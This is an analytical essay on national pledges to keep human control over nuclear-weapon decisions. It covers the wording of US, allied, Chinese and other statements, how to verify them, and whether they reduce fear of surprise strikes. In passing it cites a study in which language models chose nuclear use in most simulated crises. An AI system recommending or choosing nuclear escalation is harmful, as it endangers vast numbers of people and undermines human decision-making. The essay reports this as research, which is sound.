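Pranay Vaddi remembers this as the first such commitment by any of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and remembers Britain and France following later that year. The texts were published in a different order. Britain had promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. In August, in a joint working paper for that year's NPT review conference, the United States, Britain and France committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" sovereign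 decisions about nuclear use. Perhaps officials had settled the American wording before the American review came out.

A 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI (REAIM) produced a Blueprint for Action that repeated the working paper's wording almost exactly. Sixty-three countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Saalman notes that China and India did not endorse it, and that neither had signed the previous summit's Call to Action, which had 58 signatories.

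### Two years for one sentence

According to Vaddi, the United States worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Asia Financial reported that the official Chinese summary also included the point.

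Two years' work produced only one sentence, but the two governments were barely discussing nuclear weapons at the time. Davenport (2026) writes in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that China had ended talks on reducing nuclear risks four months earlier, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Vaddi considers it a success to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement", only a sign that the two countries share an intention.

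Neither government explained what it meant by human control. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states in general had not clearly defined which actions humans must oversee. China and the United States also define the term for the nuclear command system differently. In China it refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition includes the whole infrastructure for warning, planning, deciding and directing forces. The two governments might therefore have understood a more ambitious statement about that system differently.

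### What each wording would permit

Suppose software classifies satellite data as a missile attack, chooses targets and drafts an order. A leader sees the recommendation on a screen and approves it. Software then sends the order, and the missiles leave their silos without any action by a crew.

If an AI system classified an attack, drafted the response and sent the order, but a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons, this would be consistent with the Biden–Xi sentence. The American review, the allied working paper and the Blueprint are stricter because they also cover actions that inform and execute the decision. They would require a person to take part in all three of the AI system's steps, provided those steps count as "critical".

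In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The statement conflicts with the automatic launch in the example, but it doesn't require anyone to check the warning.

| What software does without a person | American review, allied paper and Blueprint | Section 1638 | Biden–Xi sentence |
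|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies the data as an attack | Ruled out if the step is critical | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drafts the response | Ruled out if the step is critical | Not covered | Not covered |
| Decides to use nuclear weapons | Ruled out | Ruled out by implication, since the president decides | Ruled out |
| Sends the order and fires | Ruled out if the step is critical | Ruled out | Not covered |

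The broad wording would keep people in every job in Blair's timeline, from the warning teams to the launch crews, while the Biden–Xi sentence would keep a person only in the president's job.

Each government can interpret "control" in the Biden–Xi sentence as narrowly as it likes. A generous reader might take the word to imply some independent source of information, because a leader who knows only what a machine has reported may not really control the decision.

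The broad wording is also vague. An officer who confirms the software's classification of an attack is surely performing a critical action. It is much less clear whether the analyst Shanahan worries about, whose AI-written summary might reach the president, is also performing one. The Arms Control Association takes its definition of "in the loop" from a 2012 Pentagon text on weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. That definition fits a missile better than a warning centre. It also doesn't specify how much time or evidence the operator must have, so an officer who approved every alarm would still be in the loop.

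None of the texts specifies when a human must make the decision. Leaders who switched on a fully automatic version of Perimeter would have decided in advance, and a government could call that human control over the decision. Such a system would be harder to reconcile with the broad wording, because nobody would check the sensors or approve the launch of the command rockets.

McGuire himself interprets the American promise loosely. He complains that people misstate it as a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command and control, which he calls "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning. He thinks a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but he assumes that once they are flying, AI will make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the published sentence, which applies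 "in all cases" and covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

Vaddi raises the possibility that a president could approve a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, and that autonomous conventional weapons already in the region would then find and strike the launchers without further approval. American officials ask for "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons, and Saalman thinks this difference could complicate rules for systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The conventional weapons in Vaddi's scenario would presumably fall under the looser standard, even though they would destroy the same launchers as a nuclear strike. US nuclear delivery systems have no such autonomy today. McGuire would be comfortable with a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

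### China's return to general language

In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China wrote that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. Saalman notes that China used similar language at the United Nations in 2021, before the Lima meeting. She sees the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift again.

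China doesn't seem to have withdrawn the Lima sentence. The relevant weapons in the white paper presumably include nuclear missiles. If so, the white paper covers more than the Lima sentence, because it also applies to drones and other conventional weapons, but it is less specific about nuclear use. A warning network is not obviously a weapons system, so the statement might not cover the data fusion that worries Richter and Tom. The phrase about unauthorised actions raises another difficulty, because a launch would arguably be authorised if Chinese leaders had ordered in advance that missiles should launch automatically on a confirmed warning.

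### Russia, India, Pakistan and the rest

Russia told the United Nations in December 2024, in comments on military AI, that human control over weapons that use AI is an important constraint. It also objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them. Its report to the 2026 NPT review conference went further, saying that Russia ensures human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders.

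Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association counts Russia among the states that have announced or made one. The disagreement may be over whether a description of current practice counts as a promise. The quoted wording also comes from an unofficial machine translation, so its exact phrasing is weak evidence.

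India's statement is clearer but very short. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The statement is about as narrow as the Biden–Xi sentence, but it is notable because Saalman describes India's envoys as reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI.

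Pakistan has gone further than India or China in its stated commitments. It has supported "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a phrase Russia wants to keep out of agreements, and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. By endorsing the Blueprint, it also accepted the broader language on informing and executing those decisions.

The Arms Control Association lists no statement on human control by Israel or North Korea. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, which would make a promise about them awkward. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. That could mean a launch by a machine or by officers with orders prepared in advance.

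### The Trump administration's version

When Saalman finished her survey in February 2026, she could not tell whether the American position would last. The Trump administration had not published a nuclear posture review, and its AI plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation. The administration partly answered the question in May, in its report to the NPT conference held in New York from 27 April to 22 May. It said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

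The 2026 version leaves out the words "all actions critical to". Officials may simply have shortened the sentence. But read literally, the 2022 version required a person in every critical action, while one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy the 2026 version. France's report to the conference also referred to the 2022 working paper.

During the conference Christopher Yeaw, the US official responsible for arms control, said the United States had given the other recognised nuclear powers detailed proposals for first steps. He gave transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing as examples, but did not list AI separately. Diplomats told Davenport's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, that they couldn't confirm that anyone had delivered a written proposal. In July the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations,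 and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They also agreed to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Davenport thinks this phrase is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance, so it shouldn't be read as a promise to reduce the pressure to strike first. Trump said he had received a very positive response on "denuclearization" but didn't want to say anybody had committed to it. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control.

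The United States and China agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' accounts of the AI dialogue side by side. They nearly match, although the White House called the technology "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

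The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, came closest to a new promise. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Bessent's version is broader than the Lima sentence because it includes conventional war. That could matter for nuclear stability, since a conventional attack on missile launchers would surely be a major operation. But his version may also be weaker, because a human can be "involved" in an operation without controlling the decision, and Bessent did not define "major". He also did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks.

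The Chinese account does not confirm his description. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This proposal concerns AI in general, and Xinhua mentions no military agreement. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had reported the same point about nuclear weapons.

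Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders will have another chance to put something in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Which promises bind, and whom

None of these promises is a treaty. The NPT working paper did not amend the NPT, and the countries that endorsed the Blueprint took on no legal obligation. Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control but signed nothing. If a state broke one of these promises, others could complain, but the state would not have broken the law. None of the texts provides for inspections.

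The only binding rule in this record is internal to the US government. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for the use of AI in national security (Liang 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). It prohibits agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Agencies can seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from this one.

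The rule binds government agencies but does not protect foreign states, and a president can replace it without asking Congress. The Trump administration's statement in May suggests the principle has survived, whatever happens to the framework.

The same framework allows agencies to produce intelligence reports based solely on AI, as long as they warn the reader. An analyst could receive such a report and summarise it for the president without repeating the warning. It is unclear whether that would break the nuclear rule, because an analyst would have been in the loop but nobody would have checked the AI's work. The American Civil Liberties Union criticised the framework more generally for letting agencies largely decide for themselves how to reduce the risks, without independent oversight.

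Section 1638 is harder to undo, since only Congress can repeal it. But it is a statement of policy that AI "should not" compromise human action, and such language usually guides officials without creating an enforceable rule. Section 1638 was still the only American statute on the subject that the Arms Control Association listed in July 2026. The United States therefore has the broad promise as policy, a narrower version in statute, and an even narrower one that it shares with China.

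## Would a human-authorization pledge reduce the fear of a surprise strike?

Supporters of a pledge argue that nuclear states fear a rival's machines might launch an attack that no person chose. In their view, such a launch becomes less likely if the rival promises that only a human will authorize nuclear use. They expect other states to believe the promise, and so to worry less about a surprise strike and feel less pressure to strike first.

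Each step is open to doubt. The last seems the weakest, because when states fear a surprise strike, they mostly fear one that a person would order.

### Do states fear a launch that nobody chose?

Many members of the public fear that AI could start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives reasons including decades of films and a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. In 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, partly because of AI in nuclear decisions. In the surveys about a Russian invasion of Estonia, the British public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but there was no clear effect among MPs.

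There is much less evidence about the people who plan and command nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts from around the world, in which a large majority thought technologies like AI raised the risk of inadvertent escalation. But inadvertent escalation covers much more than a machine launching by itself. It would also include an officer misreading an exercise. Shanahan, an experienced general, thinks the mere perception that a state was considering less human oversight could be destabilising, but he gives no case in which this has happened.

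Military planners may worry less about a launch without human authorization than about AI exposing their own missiles to attack. In the New York Times's review of Chinese studies, the fear that stood out was that American AI would help find and destroy China's missiles. SIPRI describes human involvement in nuclear decisions as a key focus of discussions among states, but it also warns that AI could intensify fears about whether a second strike would be credible. Diplomats may have concentrated on human involvement because governments can agree on it more easily.

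### Would the promise change what states do?

A pledge of human control can prevent leaders from handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to a computer only if they might otherwise have done so. Christopher Ford, who performed the duties of the State Department's top arms control official in 2020, thinks that if there is any decision leaders would refuse to hand over, it is this one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), he calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit".

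AI Frontiers reaches the same conclusion by arguing that politicians usually trust their own judgement. Autocrats want to share power even less, and under China's rules only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions, though a military might not advertise such a project.

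If this is right, the promise lowers a probability that was already close to zero. Russia's Perimeter system is the obvious counterexample, which Ford himself raises and believes is still in service. He also wouldn't rule anything out with North Korea. These exceptions are a problem for supporters of a pledge, because the Arms Control Association lists no promise from North Korea, and analysts disagree about whether Russia has made one.

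The promise might matter more later. A government with no interest in automation today could be tempted in fifteen years, when missiles are faster and software is more reliable. Officials who opposed automation could then cite the promise. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that militaries absorb AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that will keep changing for years. This favors promising early, before anyone has built a system they would hate to give up. The paper also notes that states like to keep their options open while a technology is new, which gives them a reason to keep the promise vague.

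Ford doubts that states would keep the pledge in an all-out nuclear war. Each side would want to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible, and he sees some logic in letting AI do this without human approval. He compares it to a warship switching its close-in guns to automatic when missiles approach. Such AI strikes would violate the Biden–Xi statement, but he suspects that nobody would care much "if the world were already burning". A surprise strike would come before that point, so his objection matters more to states that hope to keep a nuclear war limited after it has started.

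### Would rivals believe it?

Saltini and Pan (2024) point out in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there is no simple way to verify promises of human control. The basic reason, according to Horowitz, is that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is. A launch centre with a person at the desk looks much the same whether or not that person decides anything.

An unverified promise can still be informative if a dishonest state is less likely to make it than an honest one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a state has secretly built an automatic launch system. Out of 1,000 such states, 20 would have the system and 980 wouldn't. If 90 per cent of the states without the system make the promise, that is 882 honest promises. If 80 per cent of the states with the system also make it, because they risk little by lying, that adds 16 false ones. A state that has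 promised would then have about a 1.8 per cent chance of having the system, barely less than before. But if only 10 per cent of the states with the system were willing to lie, the chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent.

A state has little to deter it from breaking the pledge today, because nobody inspects for compliance and no treaty sets a penalty. The chance that a spy or defector might expose the violation is some deterrent. But rivals will find the pledge easiest to believe from a state that never wanted to automate launch decisions, and they had little reason to worry about that state in the first place.

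China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is a useful precedent because, like a human-authorization pledge, it is a statement about when leaders would launch that no inspector can check. China has repeated it since 1964, but Ford dismisses it as "increasingly non-credible". He cites 2004 guidance to China's missile forces, which considered "nuclear coercion" appropriate when a strong enemy's conventional attacks posed enormous threats. Threatening to use nuclear weapons is not the same as using them first, so the guidance doesn't prove the promise false, but it does give a suspicious rival a reason to doubt it.

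Ford is one former official and doesn't speak for every American planner. Still, his word "increasingly" is notable because China's forces have changed a great deal while its promise has hardly changed. When China had a small arsenal at low readiness, a first strike on the United States would have been suicidal, so Americans could consider one unlikely without trusting the promise. Hundreds of silos and a system for early launch now give China more options, so Americans have to rely more on the promise for reassurance. The Soviet Union also promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, but NATO went on planning much as before, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

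A promise of human control restricts a government less than a promise of no first use. A government that is losing a conventional war may have a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first, but it rarely has a strong reason to let a computer make the decision. Rivals should therefore find the promise of human control easier to believe, but they also learn less from it, because it rules out something the government probably wouldn't have done anyway.

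The other precedent is detargeting, which Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to in January 1994. Each country would stop aiming its long-range missiles at the other by the end of May. Nobody could verify compliance, because the targets were data in the missiles' computers and launch systems. Crews could also restore the old targets within minutes.

The detargeting agreement probably did make accidents less dangerous, since an American missile launched by mistake would have headed for the open ocean. It did nothing about a deliberate attack, because anyone planning one would put the targets back. In January 1995, less than eight months after the deadline, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase. Accounts differ on how dangerous the episode was, but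 detargeting gave the officers no reason to ignore the rocket, because the United States would have retargeted any missile it launched on purpose.

A pledge of human control has much the same limitation, since it addresses unintended launches but not deliberate ones. It may be harder to reverse than detargeting, at least for a state that still has crews at every step, because replacing them would mean rebuilding the system. But a state that had already automated everything except one human approval could remove that step quickly.

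### Which fears would it reach?

A state that worries about AI and a surprise attack may have several different events in mind.

| What the state fears | Who chooses the attack | Effect if the rival keeps its promise and the state believes it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine launches by itself | Nobody | Removes most of the fear |
| A leader approves a launch on a false warning | A leader whom the machine has misled | Small, unless the promise also covers the warning system |
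| A leader orders a disarming strike with AI's help | A leader who means to do it | None |
| A state hands a nuclear threat to a machine to win a crisis | A leader beforehand, a machine at the time | Removes the automated threat but leaves ordinary nuclear threats |

How much a pledge would reduce the overall fear depends on how much each event contributes to it. Suppose a leader in a crisis sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival will attack. One percentage point comes from the risk of a machine launching by itself, five from a false warning and 14 from a deliberate attack. A pledge that completely removed the first risk from the leader's estimate would lower the total to 19 per cent. Under Ellsberg's rule, that would change the leader's decision only if the threshold for striking first lay between 19 and 20 per cent.

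These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks machine launches are more likely would get a larger effect. On a quiet day, machine launches might well make up a larger share of the risk, because neither side has much reason to attack, but the total risk would be tiny.

#### A launch on a false warning

Saltini and Pan's main complaint is that an error can cause a launch even when humans are involved. They suggest tracing how this might happen step by step, as engineers do for accidents at nuclear power plants. For example, AI software might generate false data about a threat. Other systems might fail to correct it, officers might fail to check it against the original sensor readings, and a leader might then receive a recommendation to strike.

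Suppose the software reports a convincing false threat once every ten years. The other systems miss the error one time in 100, the officers miss it one time in 20, and a leader who receives the recommendation approves it one time in 100. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/100, or one in 2 million per year. If the officers come to trust the software and miss the error 14 times in 20, the chance rises to about one in 140,000 per year. The state keeps its pledge in both cases because a person authorizes the launch.

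Saltini and Pan would rather states agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million per year, and let each state decide how to stay below it. They admit that human and organisational failures are hard to include in such a calculation, and that states may be unable to measure the risk with confidence. Nobody has good figures for the example above. But they are surely right that a rival learns very little about the size of the risk from knowing that a person is involved in the process.

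Reports about conventional targeting suggest that human approval can involve little judgment. Ford cites press accounts that people under pressure to work faster rubber-stamped targets proposed by Lavender, an Israeli program used for air strikes in Gaza. With the American Maven system, one person could reportedly approve up to 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Ford says he can't judge these reports from the outside, and that both programs may work very well.

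He also thinks AI could improve a president's decision. The president now has a limited set of prepared attack plans and a few minutes to choose one. Software might let the president spare certain targets, or show how many civilians an option would kill. A pledge that kept all AI out of the decision would rule out this benefit, but the pledges states have made don't go that far.

A pledge that also covered the steps that inform the decision, as the 2022 American wording does, would help more with false warnings because it would keep warning officers in place. However, it wouldn't make them more willing to disagree with the machine.

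#### A deliberate disarming strike

A bolt from the blue is a surprise strike that a leader orders on purpose. AI could find nearly all of a rival's launchers and submarines and work out which weapons to send against each. A president could then study the plan for a week, consult advisers, decide the opportunity is worth taking and sign the order, all without breaking any promise of human control. Even the broader understanding that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, as AsiaOne reported it, requires only that humans be involved.

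In the earlier arithmetic, a surprise strike makes sense to a leader who does not fear an attack if G, the gain from disarming the rival, exceeds F, the damage from the rival's surviving weapons. The attacker's pledge that a human will authorize any launch changes neither G nor F. If AI lowers F by making the rival's weapons easier to find, the rival has as much reason to fear a strike after the pledge as before it.

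Human planners have often prepared for attacks of this general kind. Ford describes a special unit that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff created in 1982–83. One of its tasks was to explore how jamming and false signals could disrupt Soviet nuclear command, as part of a strategy against Soviet missile submarines. The US Navy was also preparing to attack those submarines in their protected waters near the Soviet coast. The planners had a full-scale war in mind, not a surprise attack in peacetime. Still, a promise of human control would not have reassured a Soviet leader who learned of these preparations, because humans had chosen to make them.

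Shanahan identifies one way a pledge might help a little. He thinks AI that could reliably find launchers and submarines would increase the incentive to strike first, and that a state would make the problem worse by combining it with automated decisions or launches. Removing the automation would remove that added danger. For instance, requiring a human decision might slow an attack on launchers that are about to move. But an attacker who had planned the strike in advance could approve the whole campaign once, before the search for the final positions began, and lose no time.

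The promise also leaves out conventional attacks on nuclear weapons. Ford worries more about these than about AI in nuclear command itself. Software that picks targets for a conventional war might recommend destroying a command centre because it controls the enemy's aircraft and tanks. If the centre also controls nuclear missiles, the enemy might conclude that a disarming attack had begun. The attacker's promise to keep humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons would make little difference to the enemy.

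Brookings recommends extending the ban on AI starting a nuclear war to conventional strikes on nuclear-capable weapons, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The advisers didn't know how many nuclear weapons were already there, and nearby Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. The extended ban would still allow a president to order such strikes.

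#### An automated threat

A pledge seems better suited to automated threats than to surprise strikes, because a government can't coerce anyone with a threat it keeps secret. A state that wants to frighten NATO away from Estonia has to announce that a computer will fire. That announcement would break the pledge, and other governments would know without inspectors. They could agree beforehand how to respond, and countries that cared about their reputation would have one more reason not to make such a threat.

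A pledge of human control would take away a dangerous tool, but a government could keep the pledge and still make a frightening nuclear threat. British MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not Putin had automated the threat. A government willing to invade a neighbour and threaten nuclear war might also not care much about its reputation for keeping promises.

### Could a pledge frighten a weaker state?

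A state that fears decapitation might feel less safe after promising human control, because it would give up a way to guarantee retaliation. In the earlier example, where the victim's surviving weapons could do 80 units of damage, an automated system raised the damage an attacker expected from 40 units to 72.

Giving up the automated system would reduce the expected damage to 40 only if the state had no other way to get the order out. Suppose it instead gave officers in a bunker advance authority to retaliate, and this left a 20 percent chance that no order would go out. The attacker would then expect 80 × 0.8, or 64 units of damage. The promise would reduce deterrence by eight units instead of 32. A state that can afford deep bunkers, reliable officers and submarines might lose almost no deterrence.

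Horowitz expects states with less confidence in their second strike to be less willing to negotiate or sign such an agreement, particularly if they fear decapitation "at machine speed". If so, the states that sign will mostly be those that had the least reason to automate. The public record only partly fits this. North Korea seems to have made no such pledge, but Pakistan, which Horowitz also names as a state that might be tempted to automate, has supported meaningful human control and urged others to do the same. Perhaps Pakistan trusts its second strike more than outsiders suppose, or perhaps it sees little sacrifice in a promise that nobody enforces.

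A pledge could also push a weak state towards a more dangerous alternative. Under a strict reading, the state couldn't build a fully automatic system that waited for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating. It could still launch on warning if a leader approved, although a false alarm could trigger such a launch much more easily than it could trigger the automatic system. So a state that kept its promise but still feared losing its leaders might rely more on early launch, which would give its rivals more reason to fear a false alarm. This risk would be smaller if the state could instead give officers advance authority to launch, though that brings the danger of an unauthorized launch.

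Another worry is that the pledge would help an attacker choose targets. If only certain people can authorize retaliation, an attacker can prevent it by killing or isolating them. Rivals have assumed this for decades, so a short public statement gives them little new information. Detailed evidence about who those people are and which communication links they rely on would give them far more.

The exchange is also unequal. When the United States promises human control, it gives up the option of automated launch, which its submarines make largely unnecessary. A country with a few vulnerable missiles would be giving up an option it might want, and would get no protection from the attack it fears most, one ordered by an American president. Its leaders could reasonably suspect that stronger countries are asking them to disarm a little first. They might be more interested in a promise not to attack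 command systems than in one about who orders a launch.

### What the promise may still be good for

Defenders of the pledge can accept much of this and still want it, because a pledge can make nuclear war less likely without making anyone feel much safer. A nuclear war started by a machine alone would be about as bad an outcome as anyone can imagine, and a promise takes little effort to make. If the pledge cut the yearly chance of such a war from two in 100,000 to one in 100,000, no leader would notice the difference in a crisis, but it would have been well worth the diplomats' time.

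Brookings uses history to argue for keeping people in charge. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the two alarms of 1983, someone showed better judgment than the doctrine of the day, and an AI trained on that doctrine might have recommended an attack or an alert. The essay acknowledges that nobody can know what an AI would have done, and that a very good one might have shown more restraint than some humans. Most of Kennedy's advisers, for example, wanted air strikes. The argument also draws on crises that ended well, where examples of good human judgment are easy to find.

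The pledge may also weaken the case for automating retaliation. Some advocates of automation will argue that a rival is probably doing it already and that humans will be too slow to respond. Their opponents could cite a mutual pledge in reply, at least if both sides believe it. The pledge is a weaker reply to the 2019 proposal for an American dead hand, which was based on concern about fast and stealthy weapons. Those weapons would leave a president just as little time if humans launched them.

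The remaining defence is that a modest promise can lead to talks about harder subjects. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues for judging the dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They would look very weak as arms control because they don't limit either country's AI and have no enforcement or verification. Lonergan notes that China's account of their meeting, which called for keeping AI under human control, echoed the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

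Other signs suggest that the Lima sentence has been a useful starting point. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts built on it in proposing further safeguards for military AI, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Perry World House hopes that concern about AI can revive broader cooperation on nuclear risks, now that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces has expired and the 2026 NPT conference has ended without an agreed document.

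But the history doesn't clearly show that the promise caused the talks. Brookings describes five years of unofficial discussions, which it ran with Tsinghua University, as the groundwork for the Biden–Xi statement, so in that case talks led to the promise. Afterwards the major nuclear powers did little to develop it, and Kimball wrote in September 2026 that they had still not held sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice. Trump and Xi might have set up their AI dialogue without the promise, because both governments had other reasons to worry about the technology.

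Kimball calls the principle of human control "necessary" but "insufficient", and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn it into operational safeguards. Saltini and Pan are more critical and think that without a limit on the overall risk of accidental launch, promises to keep humans in the loop offer little more than an "illusion of safety". The illusion would do harm if governments took no further steps, or if a leader trusted a warning more because a person had officially checked it. Evidence that either has happened is hard to find. Nuclear planners don't seem to have relaxed since Lima, which suggests that few of them have overestimated the promise.

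### An experiment that would help

No published survey, wargame or interview study seems to have tested whether a promise of human control makes a rival less afraid. The experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz come closest, but their participants all read an explicit nuclear threat, which Putin either controlled himself or had handed to a machine. People who hear nothing about automation probably assume a human is in charge, so a promise to keep it that way may have much less effect than news that a computer has taken over.

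Researchers could adapt that design. Participants would read about a crisis with a rival whose AI has become better at tracking mobile missiles and submarines. One group would read nothing more. Another would read that the rival had made a public but unverifiable promise that only a human would authorize nuclear use. A third would read an equally friendly statement about an unrelated subject, such as rescue at sea, because any goodwill might make people less afraid.

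The researchers should ask participants to estimate separately the chance that the rival's machines launch by themselves, that its leader launches on a false warning, and that its leader orders a disarming strike. Participants would then choose whether to wait, put their own forces on alert, prepare to launch on warning, or strike first. If the critics are right, the pledge will lower only the estimate for machines and leave the choices almost unchanged. If it also lowers the estimate for a deliberate strike, then people take the pledge as a sign of the rival's general intentions, and it may be worth more than its literal content.

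Half of each group should command forces that would survive any attack, and the other half should command a small arsenal that might not survive one. In another version, the participants' own country could make the pledge, to see whether those with the small arsenal became more afraid of decapitation. That would test Horowitz's prediction more directly than counting which governments have signed.

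The study would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to detect an average change of three percentage points, if people's estimates typically vary by about 28 points. Researchers can recruit that many members of the public but not that many generals. With officials and retired officers, they could show each person several versions of the crisis, as Schwartz and Horowitz did with MPs, though participants might then guess what the researchers were testing.

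A study with only American and British participants wouldn't be enough, since the question is partly how Chinese, Russian, Indian and Pakistani planners would react. Their governments may not let them take part, but researchers could at least interview retired officers and run unofficial wargames with mixed teams, in which each side could make the pledge, break it secretly and decide how far to believe the other. Still, participants would know that nobody's country was at stake, and a real leader with seven minutes to decide might not remember the pledge.

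## How could a pledge be made believable, and what else would reduce the fear?

A promise of human control would reassure rivals more if it were hard for a state to make without intending to keep it. Inspections can have this effect on promises about missiles and submarines, because these are large. Lin points out that satellites could watch a country build silos or test missiles, but AI developers work indoors. Even an inspector inside a command post couldn't tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code running on it, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose or install different code the day after the inspector left. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

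Fujimoto (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is more hopeful, and thinks that decades of controlling nuclear, chemical and biological weapons offer useful precedents for verification. Those precedents probably help most with hardware. Inspectors could check that a launch centre has a switch that only a person can turn, and that no cable bypasses it. But they would also have to rule out a hidden automatic route elsewhere. If one of the roughly 150 systems in American command and control contained such a route, inspectors who examined 15 of them would have about a 10 per cent chance of including that system, and they might still not recognise the route.

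Inspection could also give an attacker the details needed for a decapitation strike, such as which communication links carry the launch order and how long the order takes to arrive. A state with few command posts would risk the most by opening them to inspectors, but rivals may also suspect it most of automating its launch decisions.

### Partial remedies

A domestic law can make cheating on a pledge harder, because engineers, budget officials and auditors would have to break the law or keep quiet. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban spending "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system", as Su and colleagues describe. Such a law would give outsiders some reassurance in a country where the legislature controls the money and journalists can report leaks. It would reassure them much less in China or North Korea, where the ruling party could ignore its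 own law without anyone finding out.

Rivals can compare published doctrine with their own intelligence. India, for example, has announced that only a political council, advised by an executive council, can authorise nuclear use. But official statements often leave room for change. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", wording that does not rule it out later.

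Governments could also exchange information about their procedures. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and wants independent audits. A state could describe the results of a fail-safe review, in which it looks for ways its own systems might cause an unintended launch. The United States conducted one in 2022.

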